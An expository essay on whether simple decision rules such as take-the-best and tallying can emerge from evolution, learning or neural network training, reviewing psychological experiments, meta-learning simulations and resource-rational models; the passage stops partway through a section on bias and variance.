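# Whether simple heuristics can emerge from complex learned or optimised processes

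## What a heuristic is, and what it means for one to emerge

A heuristic is a decision rule that ignores part of the available information. Psychologists study heuristics in human judgement, biologists study them in animals as "rules of thumb", and computer scientists write them into programs and look for them inside programs that learn from data. Most such rules have a long history. Natural selection works over many generations, a person gathers experience over years, and training a large neural network adjusts billions of numbers. These fields disagree about whether such long and complex processes can produce simple rules, partly because they interpret the evidence differently and partly because they mean different things by "simple".

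The question depends on the distinction between a selecting process and the learned procedure it produces. The selecting process is the evolution, learning or training that shapes how an agent decides. The learned procedure is what the agent then uses to make each decision. The two need not be equally complex.

Evolution can take a very long time to arrive at a procedure that can be described in a few sentences. The ant *Leptothorax albipennis* nests in narrow cracks in rock, and a scout has to judge whether a crack is large enough. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) describe its method in *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb*. The scout walks about the cavity for a fixed time, laying a scent trail of its own, and leaves. Later it returns, walks a different irregular path, and judges the size by how often it crosses its old trail. The crossing rate is inversely proportional to the area, so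 a small nest produces many crossings. Nests with half the area of others gave 1.96 times the crossing rate, where exact inverse proportionality would give 2.

The ant's rule is short only because the ant already has the right equipment, including a scent that it can tell from other ants' scents. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer make the general point that complex abilities allow heuristics to be simple. For example, when a ball is already high in the air and coming straight towards a fielder, the fielder can meet it by running so that its angle above the horizon stays constant, without calculating a trajectory. But keeping one's eyes on a moving ball takes a good deal of visual machinery. Any claim that a rule is simple therefore assumes some abilities, and a critic can fairly ask what those abilities require.

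Machine learning has its own version of the distinction. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate it with a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible shapes for one that would keep water in the bottle; the cap itself searches for nothing. Plants are similar, on their account, since they carry out responses that evolution tuned in advance. Humans are different, because the human brain also searches, comparing plans and picking one. (A trained system that does this is a learned optimiser.)

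A heuristic emerges when a selection process produces it without anyone having written it in. This is normal in machine learning. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) notes that developers design the rules of training, not the specific behaviours that result.

### Take-the-best, tallying and the weighted sum

*Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics as "efficient cognitive processes, conscious or unconscious, that ignore part of the information". This definition leaves open whether a heuristic is accurate, which matters because the classical view in psychology was that people who save effort by ignoring information make more errors. It also leaves open what sort of information is ignored. A rule can stop before it has looked at every fact, or it can look at every fact and disregard how much each one matters.

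Take-the-best is a rule of the kind that stops early. It applies when someone has to pick the higher of two options on a quantity that is out of sight, for example which of two cities has more inhabitants. The chooser has only cues, pieces of information that help to predict the answer, such as whether a city is a state capital. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, split the rule into three parts:

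1. Search: go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the most valid.
2. Stopping: stop at the first cue on which the two options differ.
3. Decision: choose the option that this cue favours. If no cue tells the options apart, guess.

Cue validity measures how often a cue is right when it gives an answer at all. If a cue picks the correct option in *C* pairs and the wrong one in *W* pairs, its validity is

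*v* = *C* / (*C* + *W*).

Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, calculate the validity of three cues for comparing the sizes of three German cities. In their data, Hamburg is the largest, followed by Essen and then Düsseldorf. Only Hamburg has a football team in the national league, so that cue correctly picks Hamburg over each of the other two and has a validity of 1. Hamburg and Düsseldorf are state capitals and Essen is not. That cue is right about Hamburg and Essen, wrong about Düsseldorf and Essen, and does not distinguish Hamburg from Düsseldorf, so its validity is 1/2. A single letter on the car licence plate, supposedly the mark of a big city, wrongly favours Essen and Düsseldorf over Hamburg, so its validity is 0. The validities differ on the full list of cities, but the three cues rank in the same order. Validity ignores ties,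 so a cue can have a validity of 1 and still be of little use if it rarely distinguishes between two options.

Tallying ignores differences in how much the cues matter. It counts the cues in favour of each option and chooses the option with the higher count. A version for judging one case at a time checks whether the count reaches a threshold instead of comparing options. Wang and colleagues cite Allan Lichtman's method for forecasting American presidential elections, which uses thirteen true-or-false statements about the party in power and predicts that the party will win if at least eight favour it.

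Both heuristics are usually compared with a weighted sum, which multiplies each cue by its importance and adds up the results. Statisticians commonly estimate the weights by multiple regression, which finds the weights that best fit known cases. Unlike validity, which is measured for each cue separately, regression accounts for overlap between cues, so a cue gets a large weight if it adds much to what the other cues already reveal.

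Now take three yes-or-no cues, numbered in order of validity. Option A has cue 1 and nothing else. Option B has cues 2 and 3. The three rules choose as follows under two different sets of weights:

| Weights of cues 1, 2, 3 | Weighted sum | Take-the-best | Tallying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | A (4 against 3) | A | B (1 cue against 2) |
| 4, 3, 2 | B (4 against 5) | A | B (1 cue against 2) |

Take-the-best stops at cue 1 in both rows, so it chooses A without using cues 2 and 3, which favour B. With weights 4, 2 and 1, this is the right choice, because cues 2 and 3 add up to 3, which is less than the 4 for cue 1. With weights 4, 3 and 2, they add up to 5, so the right choice is B.

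Harmless weights are non-compensatory, meaning that each weight is larger than all the smaller ones together. With the cues ordered from largest weight to smallest, *w*ⱼ > *w*ⱼ₊₁ + *w*ⱼ₊₂ + … for every cue *j* except the last. Wang and colleagues credit Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage with the proof that take-the-best and the weighted sum then always agree. If two options first differ on cue *j*, the earlier cues add the same amount to both. Cue *j* gives one option a lead of *w*ⱼ, and the later cues cannot reverse it because their weights add up to less than *w*ⱼ. With weights 4, 2 and 1, for example, the weighted sum equals the cues read as a binary number, so option A, with cues 100, scores four and option B, with cues 011, scores three.

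The proof requires the cues to have the same order by weight as by validity, but overlap between cues can make the two orders differ. Even if the weights are not the sizes the proof requires, take-the-best and the weighted sum may disagree on few pairs of options. Three yes-or-no cues allow eight profiles, and therefore 28 pairs of options with different profiles. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the two methods disagree only on the pair in the example. How often real problems have a helpful structure, and how well take-the-best does on them, is disputed.

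Agreement of this kind also makes it hard to find out which rule an agent is using. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer discuss Mandeep Dhami's study of bail decisions in London courts. A decision tree that checks a few cues one at a time, and decides on the first that gives a reason to be strict, typically predicted between 85 and 92 per cent of decisions in cases not used to build it. The magistrates, however, said they carefully reviewed many factors in line with the law. They may have used the simple rule without knowing it, but a rival rule that considers all the cues also predicted the decisions well, and Hutchinson and Gigerenzer accept that outcomes alone give no convincing evidence of what information the magistrates considered. Wang and colleagues distinguish process models, which specify the steps from information to decision, from "as-if" models, which aim only to predict the decision.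 Hubinger and colleagues similarly hold that whether a machine searches depends on its internal structure and cannot be settled by its behaviour. Because the claim that a heuristic has emerged is about process, it needs evidence of how the system reaches its decisions.

### The cost of finding a rule

A procedure can be easy to run but hard to find. Take-the-best ranks cues by validity, which takes one pass through the known cases, but another order may make fewer mistakes. Schmitt and Martignon proved that finding the order that makes the fewest mistakes on a given list of pairs is NP-complete. This means that no algorithm can solve the problem in a time bounded by a fixed power of its size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. If P and NP differ, no algorithm that fast can even guarantee to stay within a constant factor of the fewest possible mistakes. A computer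 can try all 362,880 orders of nine cues, but twenty cues have more than two billion billion orders.

This is a very clear example of a complex selection process with a simple result, since whoever receives the finished order only has to read down a list. It is less clear whether the difficulty of finding the best order matters for evolution or learning in practice. The proof concerns the worst case among all possible lists. In simulations that Hutchinson and Gigerenzer report, take-the-best stayed accurate when the cue order only roughly matched validity, so a good order may be much easier to find than the best one.

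### Three measures of simplicity

*Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) describes a decision tree that sorts heart-attack patients by risk. If the patient's systolic blood pressure is 91 or below, the risk is high. If it is above 91 and the patient is no older than 62.5, the risk is low. For older patients, the classification depends on whether their heartbeat is abnormally quick. Todd and Gigerenzer call this procedure fast because it involves little computation and frugal because it uses little information. They also note that building such a tree can require a lot of computation.

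This tree is both fast and frugal, but a frugal rule can also be slow. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, instructed 99 people to use take-the-best and 107 to use tallying, and had them compare pairs of countries on seven economic statistics. A tick, a cross or an equals sign marked how a country did on each statistic, and the order of the statistics changed on every trial. Take-the-best needs less of this information, yet the people using it were slower. When people had only two seconds for each choice, the take-the-best group followed its rule much less often, while the tallying group kept following its own. The experimenters also excluded 26 people from the take-the-best group, for mistakes in practice or missed deadlines, and only one from the tallying group. Tallying was probably easier because people can judge the number of ticks at a glance, whereas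 they have to search a shuffled list for the most valid cue. In a second experiment, the experimenters changed the display to remove that search and make summing harder, and the advantage reversed. Because the participants were following instructions, the result does not show which rule people use when left alone. It does show that the amount of computation depends on the system that runs the rule as well as on the rule itself.

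Description length, the number of bits needed to write a procedure down, gives yet another ranking. With nine cues, as in the German cities problem, and leaving aside the general instructions for each rule, tallying needs nine bits, one for the direction of each cue. Take-the-best also needs the order of the cues. 19 bits are enough to pick out one of the 362,880 possible orders, so its total is 28. A weighted sum with 16-bit weights needs 144. Tallying is the shortest to write down, although it looks at every cue and take-the-best usually does not.

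The gap between description length and computation becomes enormous in larger procedures. A lookup table stores an answer for every situation in advance. A table for all pairs of nine-cue profiles would have 262,144 entries, and using it would take a single step. Chess players use far bigger tables for endgames, which record the outcome under perfect play of positions with few pieces left. Lichess' *Op1* announces one that covers only part of the positions with eight pieces and takes up 63 TiB, about 69 trillion bytes. The chess program in *Toledo Atomchess Game* fits into 326 bytes because it works out its moves by searching through possible continuations when its turn comes.

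The comparison is not quite fair, since the table is perfect within its range and the tiny program looks only a few moves ahead. A program that matched the table by searching every position to the end of the game could still be short, but it would be too slow to be practical. In effect, the table stores the results of that search. Tables themselves also show a trade-off between size and speed. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues found in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data* that the most compact format they examined was also the slowest to answer queries.

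The result of a selecting process may depend on whether the process favours short descriptions or short running times. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long and complicated maze. A list of every turn takes many bits to write down but almost no computation to follow. A general program for finding a path through any maze is short, but it has to search each time it runs. A process that favours short descriptions may settle on the general program even if it has only ever encountered one maze. A process that penalises running time may instead do the search beforehand and produce ready-made rules. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about training, but it still means that a "preference for simplicity" predicts nothing until someone specifies how simplicity is measured.

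### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function, for instance one that turns negative totals into zero. The last layer produces the network's output. To train the network, developers start with random weights and feed it examples. A program scores each output, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would make the score better or worse, and moves all the weights a little in the better direction. It repeats this a great many times. Language models learn to predict the next piece of a text this way. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for what the system did. The repeated adjustment is the selecting process, and the trained network carries out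 the learned procedure.

Although every neuron computes something close to a weighted sum, the whole network may follow a much simpler rule, or a much more elaborate one. OpenAI's researchers found a simple rule in a language model that they had trained on Python code while forcing nearly all of its weights to be zero. A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Two neurons in an early layer detect the opening mark and its kind, and a later step copies the kind to the end of the string. This small circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. These tests provide evidence about process, which the bail decisions could not. However, the model was small and built to be easy to interpret, and large parts of even these models remain unexplained.

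### Five views

On what selecting processes leave behind, researchers hold five main views:

1. Information and computation have costs, so a selecting process that sets these costs against accuracy will arrive at simple rules wherever further effort no longer pays.
2. Simple rules arise because they fit the structure of the environment, and when data are scarce they can predict better than rules that use more information.
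3. The best learner weighs all the evidence it has, and rules such as take-the-best and tallying are limiting cases of what it does.
4. A trained network is a bag of heuristics, a large collection of simple rules whose separate votes add up to an answer.
5. Training also produces general procedures, among them look-ahead, in which a system works out the consequences of possible actions before choosing one.

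## First view: optimisation under limited resources produces simple rules

In classical economics, a rational chooser takes the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The theory leaves out the work of finding that option. People, animals and machines have limited time and computing power, so a slightly worse choice made quickly can be worth more than the best choice made after a long calculation. In the first view, a procedure's score is therefore the average payoff of its choices minus a penalty for the computation it uses. Psychologists call the procedure with the highest score resource-rational.

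Suppose a correct choice is worth ten points more than a wrong one. Choosing by the best cue alone is correct 80 per cent of the time, and consulting all the other cues as well would raise that to 83 per cent. The other cues therefore add an average of 0.3 points per choice. If reading and combining them uses resources worth more than that, the best procedure ignores them, which makes it a heuristic. A selection process that accounts for both accuracy and resource use should arrive at this heuristic, however long and complicated the process itself is.

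Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd objected to this argument in 1999. Working out when further thought is no longer worthwhile can take as much computation as solving the whole problem, so an agent that tried to do it would save nothing. Binz, Gershman and colleagues, in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, answer that the optimisation happens over a much longer time, for example during evolution, and that the agent only runs the result. This is the distinction between a selecting process and a learned procedure. But their answer needs a demonstration that some selecting process arrives at the heuristics psychologists have described without anyone writing them in.

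### Adding description length to the training objective

Binz and colleagues trained a neural network to compare two options on four numerical cues and predict which was higher on an unseen quantity. That quantity was a weighted sum of the cues plus random noise. Each task consisted of ten comparisons with the same weights. The weights then changed, so the network had to learn afresh in every task from feedback about which option was higher. A statistician who knew how the tasks worked and used all the data would be right about 85 per cent of the time by the tenth comparison. Since the quantity was always based on a weighted sum, the set-up did not obviously favour heuristics.

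The network is recurrent, meaning that its activity carries over from one step to the next and serves as a memory. Each comparison has four steps:

1. The network receives the cues of the previous pair, together with the winner.
2. It combines them with its activity from earlier comparisons and produces an estimate of the four cue weights, with a margin of uncertainty for each.
3. A fixed formula multiplies the estimated weights by the differences between the two new options and converts the total into a probability that the first option is better. Greater uncertainty pulls this probability towards one half.
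4. The network learns which option won, and the cycle repeats.

The network learns at two speeds. Slow training adjusts the strengths of its connections over a million rounds of 32 tasks each. After that the connections stay fixed, and the network learns the cue weights of a new task only through its changing activity. This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. The slow training is the selecting process, and the learned procedure is the finished network, which works out a decision rule afresh for each task.

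Training minimises the sum of two terms:

loss = prediction error + *β* × description length

The prediction error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual winner, summed over the comparisons in a task. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the error, 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most.

The description length here is the number of bits needed to record the network's connections. Training keeps a range of values for each connection, and a connection that works equally well anywhere within a wide range takes fewer bits to record than one that needs an exact value. The calculation also favours values of zero, so connections that contribute little tend to disappear. The number *β* sets how much accuracy training gives up to save a bit. Binz and colleagues started from a network trained with *β* at zero and then raised *β*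 gradually, so any simple rule had to emerge from a more complex one.

A mathematical argument suggests that heuristics will not last when *β* is zero. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, explain it with a biologist who has found three insects of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 centimetres long, with an average of 14.3. The biologist also knows that species' average lengths have a mean of 10 centimetres and a standard deviation of 3, and that individual lengths within a species have a standard deviation of 2. Bayesian inference, the standard rule for combining prior knowledge with data, then gives an estimate of 13.8. Averaged over all the species the biologist might meet, no method scores better than Bayesian inference on the logarithmic measure. A network trained on that measure alone should therefore come close to Bayesian inference, provided that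 it is large enough and that training finds the best solution. No theorem guarantees the second condition, but in practice such networks often come close.

To see which rule a network had adopted, Binz and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists developed to measure inequality of income. For *d* cue weights, with any minus signs removed, it is

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ| / (2*d* Σᵢ *w*ᵢ).

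The top line adds up the differences between all pairs of weights, counting each pair twice. With weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the non-zero weight differs by 1 from each of the other three, so the top line is 2 × 3 = 6. The bottom line is 2 × 4 × 1 = 8, so the coefficient is 0.75, the highest value possible with four cues. With weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, all the differences are zero, so the coefficient is 0.

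| Cue weights | Gini coefficient | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Equal weighting |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.25 | Weighted sum |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 0.38 | Weighted sum with non-compensatory weights |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | Single cue |

Equal weighting is the version of tallying for numerical cues. It adds up the cues without regard to their importance. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally a rule weights the cues, not how often two rules agree. For example, the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 always lead to the same choice as take-the-best on yes-or-no cues, but their coefficient is only about half the maximum.

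### Which rules the training produced

Binz and colleagues trained separate networks in three environments. In one, the cues always came in order of importance, but a high value on a cue could be good or bad. In another, high values were always good, but the order of importance was unknown. The third environment supplied neither kind of information.

With *β* at 0.01, the network given the ranking had Gini coefficients close to the maximum, meaning it used only the most important cue. This is equivalent to take-the-best when cues are numbers, because two options almost always differ on the first cue and the search stops there. The network given the directions had coefficients close to zero, which means equal weighting. In the environment with neither kind of information, the coefficients covered the whole range, as expected of weighted sums.

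These results make sense given that each task lasts only ten comparisons. If the most important cue is known, the network only has to learn whether high values of it are good or bad, and it doesn't need connections for the other three. If the directions of all the cues are known, the network can add up the cues without learning anything. Without either piece of knowledge, it has no simple rule to rely on, because any given cue may be unimportant and a plain sum may add good signs to bad ones. The penalty on description length therefore produced a heuristic only when the environment also contained a regularity that made the heuristic nearly as good as the full calculation.

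The networks trained with *β* at zero leaned towards the same heuristics at the start of a task and moved to weighted sums as more results came in. Their early preference comes from the shortage of data, not from a resource cost, because they had none. The second view builds its main argument on this shortage. Adding the resource cost made the networks keep to the simple rule until the end of the task.

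The training penalised the number of bits needed to describe the network, not the number of cues it used or steps it took. In the environment with known rankings, networks with shorter descriptions also happened to use less information. In the environment with known directions, the network used all four cues, so its rule was short but not frugal.

In a precursor to this study, *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, Binz and Endres (2019) varied *β* across networks trained to choose repeatedly between two slot machines whose average payouts they had to discover. Under a strong resource penalty, the networks mostly picked the machine with the better estimated payout. Under weaker penalties, they took more account of how uncertain each estimate was, and they earned more. Binz and Endres compared the networks with existing data on 44 people, each of whom had played 20 such games of ten choices. For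 42 of the 44, the set of networks explained the choices much better than a rule that uses only estimated payouts. Different people matched different values of *β*, which suggests that some of the variety in human strategies could come from differences in *β* alone. However, one middle value matched nobody, and Binz and Endres had no explanation for that.

### Three experiments with people

The simulations predict that people who know the ranking should use one cue, those who know the directions should weight the cues equally, and those who know neither should use a weighted sum. Binz and colleagues tested this on students in Marburg, who saw pairs of aliens with numerical attributes and predicted which would win a sports competition, with feedback after every answer. Each student did 30 tasks of ten comparisons, with new attribute weights in every task. The experimenters then calculated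 which of several models best explained each student's answers.

| What the students knew | Cues | Students | Average correct | Predicted rule | Students it described best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of importance | 4 | 28 | 68.3% | Single cue | 23 |
| Directions | 4 | 24 | 73.9% | Equal weighting | 24 |
| Neither | 2 | 27 | 71.6% | Weighted sum, as inferred by the network | 22 |

The match is close. In the experiment with known rankings, the evidence was decisive for 19 of the 23 students who used a single cue, and in the experiment with known directions it was decisive for all 24. Three of the five exceptions in the last row also combined the cues in a weighted sum, but as an ideal statistician would rather than as the network does. In all three experiments, students whose choices matched a higher *β* tended to answer faster. The correlations were moderate, but they give some reason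 to think *β* reflects a real difference in effort.

The evidence in the last row is weaker than it looks. Binz and colleagues first ran that experiment with four cues, as in the other two experiments. The 23 students averaged only 57.1 per cent correct, and just 14 did better than chance. The network best described nine of them, equal weighting six, and various other models the rest. People used weighted sums, as the theory predicted, only after the experimenters cut the number of cues to two, which made the task much easier.

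It is also unclear where the students' rules came from. The students improved within each task but not from one task to the next, and Binz and colleagues take this as a sign that they had acquired their strategies before the experiment. But the experimenters had told them that the attributes appeared in order of importance, or that higher values were always better. A student could have taken the first statement as advice to look at the top line and the second as advice to add everything up. The experiments show that people choose heuristics that suit what they know, but not whether those heuristics came from evolution, experience or a moment's thought about the instructions. Binz and colleagues leave open the timescale on which the learning took place.

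The results may still help to explain why earlier research was so inconsistent. According to their review, most of the support for one-reason rules came from studies in which people had to spend money or time to get information, or had to recall it from memory. In one of these, Bröder and Schiffer classified 72 per cent of people as users of take-the-best when their working memory was heavily loaded, against 56 per cent when it was not. When all the information was in plain view, most studies found that people combined several cues. The Marburg students could also see all the information, yet they used heuristics whenever they knew the ranking or the directions. Difficulty in getting information is therefore not the only thing that leads people to simple rules.

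### Choosing the next calculation

While the network was penalised for storage, another line of work penalises each step of thinking. Falk Lieder, Paul Krueger and Thomas Griffiths introduced this approach for risky choices in 2017. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) extended it and tested it on a large scale.

The idea is to treat a single decision as a series of smaller ones. At each point, the chooser can either do one more calculation, which costs something and changes what the chooser believes, or stop and take the option that now looks best. A decision strategy is then a complete set of instructions for what to do next in every possible state of belief. The best strategy is the one that maximises the average of

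expected payoff of the chosen option − *λ* × number of calculations,

where *λ* is the price of one calculation. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a meta-level Markov decision process, and they originally studied it to help machines use their computing time well.

Krueger and colleagues applied the method to a game that makes the calculations visible. The player chooses one of six gambles, then a random draw produces one of four outcomes. Each gamble has its own payoff for each outcome. The player can see how likely each outcome is, but all 24 payoffs start hidden. Clicking on a payoff reveals it for a fixed fee.

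Suppose that one outcome has a probability of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each. The payoffs vary around zero with a standard deviation of 75 points, as in the low-stakes version of the game. The player clicks on the likely outcome for the first gamble and finds 100 points. Since the unseen payoffs average zero, the first gamble is now worth 70 points. Looking at the likely outcome for the second gamble would change the player's choice only if it revealed more than 100 points, which has about a 9 per cent chance of happening. This click would improve the final choice by about 2.2 points on average, so it is worth making if the fee is 1 or 2 points, but not if it is 4 or 8. If the first click had found only 20 points, the second would be worth about 14.7, more than any fee in the experiment. Clicks on the unlikely outcomes would be worth almost nothing in either case.

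A player who follows this arithmetic will look only at the most likely outcome, one gamble at a time, and stop on finding a payoff that is good enough. This heuristic follows from the prices and probabilities alone.

The example looks only one click ahead. A full solution has to account for all the clicks that might follow, and there are too many possible states of belief to go through. Krueger and colleagues therefore approximated the solution with a learning algorithm. It estimates the value of a click by blending three quantities that are easier to calculate: the gain from this click alone, the gain from knowing everything about the gamble in question, and the gain from knowing everything about all the gambles. The algorithm learned the best blend separately for 50 versions of the game, which differed in the fee, the size of the payoffs and how far one outcome dominated the others. For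 each version it tried 500 blends, testing each on 10,000 simulated decisions.

Four main strategies came out of this search:

- **Weighted sum.** Reveal nearly everything and choose the gamble with the highest expected payoff. The algorithm rarely did this unless clicks were free.
- **Take-the-best.** Reveal all six payoffs for the most likely outcome and choose the highest. The outcomes play the part of cues here, and their probabilities indicate their importance. The algorithm did this more often when one outcome was much likelier than the rest.
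- **Take-the-best with early stopping.** Go through the payoffs for the most likely outcome only until one is high enough. This became more common as the fee rose.
- **Early stopping with a second look.** Start with the most likely outcome, then check the second most likely outcome for the most promising gambles. This became more common as the stakes rose.

Psychologists already knew the weighted sum, take-the-best and the general idea of satisficing, which means accepting the first option that is good enough. The two strategies with early stopping were new, although the 2017 study had already found a combination of take-the-best and satisficing. New strategies are useful evidence because nobody could have built into the method a rule they had not thought of.

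The experimenters then had 2,368 people each play 20 rounds of one of the 50 versions. The players used all four strategies. When fees, stakes and probabilities changed, they mostly shifted between strategies in the directions the algorithm predicted. But they also used a fifth strategy that the algorithm never used, which was to choose a gamble without looking at anything. On average they made 3.8 fewer clicks than the algorithm and earned 57.1 per cent as many points.

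Agreement on individual rounds was poor. Krueger and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.16 for the four main strategies, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They attribute 63 per cent of the gap in performance to people using a different strategy from the algorithm's in a given round, and more than half of that to blind guessing when some information was worth buying. Another 23 per cent would disappear if each click carried a hidden cost of 2.1 points, perhaps for the effort of clicking and taking in the number. The theory therefore predicts how people as a group will respond to a change in prices much better than what one person will do next.

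Players made 0.62 fewer clicks for each extra second they thought before their first click. Choosing a frugal strategy may itself take some thought. The model leaves this out, since it penalises revealing payoffs but not deciding which payoff to reveal. This revives part of Gigerenzer and Todd's objection. A process that selects strategies can do this work in advance for familiar situations, but someone in an unfamiliar one still has to work out which of the available strategies fits.

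### Catching a ball

The fielder's rule of keeping the ball at a constant angle is a physical example. Some researchers took it as evidence against optimisation, because the fielder seems to react to the ball without predicting anything.

Boris Belousov and colleagues challenged that contrast in *Catching Heuristics Are Optimal Control Policies* (2016). They treated catching as a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system as well as possible over time. Their simulated catcher saw the ball imprecisely and with a delay. Under some conditions of noise and delay, when the catcher had time to keep watching the ball, the best way to run matched the known catching heuristics. It was better to predict where the ball would land when the reaction time took up too much of the flight.

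This result describes the catcher's behaviour but doesn't show what process produces it, since a catcher who solved the whole control problem at every moment would run along the same path. But it removes one reason to doubt the first view. If the heuristic yields the best available movements with far less computation, a selection process that penalises computation should favour it.

### The choice of costs and strategies

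In all this work, researchers choose how to penalise computation and which strategies are possible. A critic can say that these choices determine which heuristics emerge, and there is evidence for this. Binz and colleagues note that models which assemble strategies from elementary steps, like the 2017 model, produce one-reason rules easily but equal weighting only with difficulty. A penalty on each step favours looking at one cue and stopping. If researchers instead penalise a network's description length, the penalty can be as small for a rule that uses all four cues as for a rule that uses one. Models based on Bayesian inference, which belong to the third view, produce equal weighting easily but need an extra component to produce one-reason rules.

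Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, provide an even more direct example. Their model has two networks. The first proposes an action, and training penalises this network's description length. The second can override the proposal, and training penalises it more the further it departs from the proposal. On the alien task with known rankings, the model as a whole used a single cue, like the students. When the researchers reduced the penalty for overriding, the model switched to a weighted sum, while the first network still favoured the single cue. The task was the same in both cases, so the change in penalty alone determined whether the model behaved heuristically.

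The objection has less force against the experiment with gambles, because the fee for each click was part of the game and the same formula had to predict behaviour in 50 different versions. It applies more strongly to the hidden cost of 2.1 points, which Krueger and colleagues chose afterwards to match the number of clicks people made. If researchers can add hidden costs freely, they can make almost any behaviour look optimal. The alien experiments are somewhere in between. Binz and colleagues fitted *β* to each student, but their main prediction, about which kind of knowledge leads to which rule, came from simulations with a single value of *β*. That value produced heuristics in two environments and none in the third, so it did not by itself force the network to use simple rules.

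The limited range of possible strategies is a harder problem. The network for the alien task always combines its estimates in a weighted sum. Using a single cue and weighting all cues equally are the two extremes of that formula, so training could reach them by adjusting four numbers. It could not have found a rule of a different form, such as one that skips a cue when the difference between the options is too small to matter. In the game with gambles, the algorithm could click in any order, but it discovered simple ways of gathering information for an agent that always updated its beliefs exactly and without penalty. Binz and colleagues also admit that their invented training tasks may not represent the decisions people face in life, and they suggest using a collection of real ones.

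Even so, penalising description length may be less arbitrary than it appears. Moskovitz and colleagues trained one agent with this penalty and another without it, then gave both new tasks from the same domain. The agent trained with the penalty learned faster, both in a maze with new destinations and when learning to run. If shorter procedures carry over better to new situations, a selection process that rewards success in new situations will favour them even when memory is unlimited. The argument then depends on how well simple rules predict rather than on scarce resources, and the second view starts from this point.

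Computation certainly carries some penalty for evolved brains, because neurons use energy and slow decisions can be fatal, although nobody knows the penalty's exact size. The argument applies less clearly to artificial networks. Developers usually train them to reduce prediction error or increase reward, with at most a mild penalty on large weights. This is closer to training with *β* at zero, where the networks stopped using heuristics as they gathered more data.

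### Language models that search for heuristic programs

Since about 2024, computer scientists have also used language models to search for heuristics written as programs. Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum (2026), in *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics*, describe the common pattern, in which a language model proposes a change to a program, another program runs and scores the new version, and a selection rule determines whether to keep it. The language model replaces the random mutation used in older methods that imitate evolution. Some methods give it only the scores of earlier attempts, while others also give it their code or a written diagnosis of what went wrong.

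Yu, Yang and Fan (2026), in *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization*, added a step in which a language model writes code to measure how good solutions differ from poor ones. Their method did better than earlier methods on all four practical problems they tested, including scheduling airline crews and planning deliveries with time limits. In this field, however, a heuristic is a program that finds good solutions without guaranteeing the best, and it may be long and use all the information it has. The score that Yu and colleagues set out to maximise compares the cost of a program's solution with that of the best known solution. It has no term for program length, so a short program would win only if it solved the problems better.

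## Second view: simple rules arise because they fit the environment

Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd, John Hutchinson and their colleagues hold that a rule that ignores information can predict better than one that uses all of it. They therefore dispute the view that simple rules only save effort, which would make such rules useless to an agent with unlimited time and computing power. If they are right, a selection process that rewards only correct decisions could arrive at a heuristic even when computation is unlimited.

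Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, call this a less-is-more effect. They mean that beyond some point more information or computation makes decisions worse, regardless of the effort involved, not that the least information is best. That point differs between environments, so a rule can only be judged good or bad for a particular environment. The study of which rules succeed in which environments, and why, is called ecological rationality.

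Throwing information away can help real agents because they have to learn what is useless from a limited number of cases. A perfect reasoner would gain nothing from it, since it would already know what to disregard.

### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the difficulty with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomial curves to random samples of 30 days and used the curves to predict temperatures on the other days. A polynomial has one more adjustable number than its degree, so curves of higher degree can bend more freely. Each extra number brought the curve closer to the sampled temperatures, but predictions for the other days were best at degree 4 and got worse at higher degrees, because the more flexible curves also followed warm and cold spells that happened to fall in the sample.

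Statisticians describe this by imagining that the same method learns many times over, each time from a different sample. Bias is the distance between the average of its predictions and the truth. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. The average squared error is then

error = bias² + variance + noise,

where noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. Suppose the true value for a certain day is 50 degrees, and two methods each predict it from five different samples:

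| Method | Predictions | Average | Bias² | Variance | Bias² + variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 47, 48, 48, 48, 49 | 48 | 4 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Flexible | 44, 47, 50, 53, 56 | 50 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The flexible method's predictions are right on average, but four of the five are off by at least three degrees. An agent has only one sample, its own experience, so it benefits little from a method that is right on average over samples it never had.

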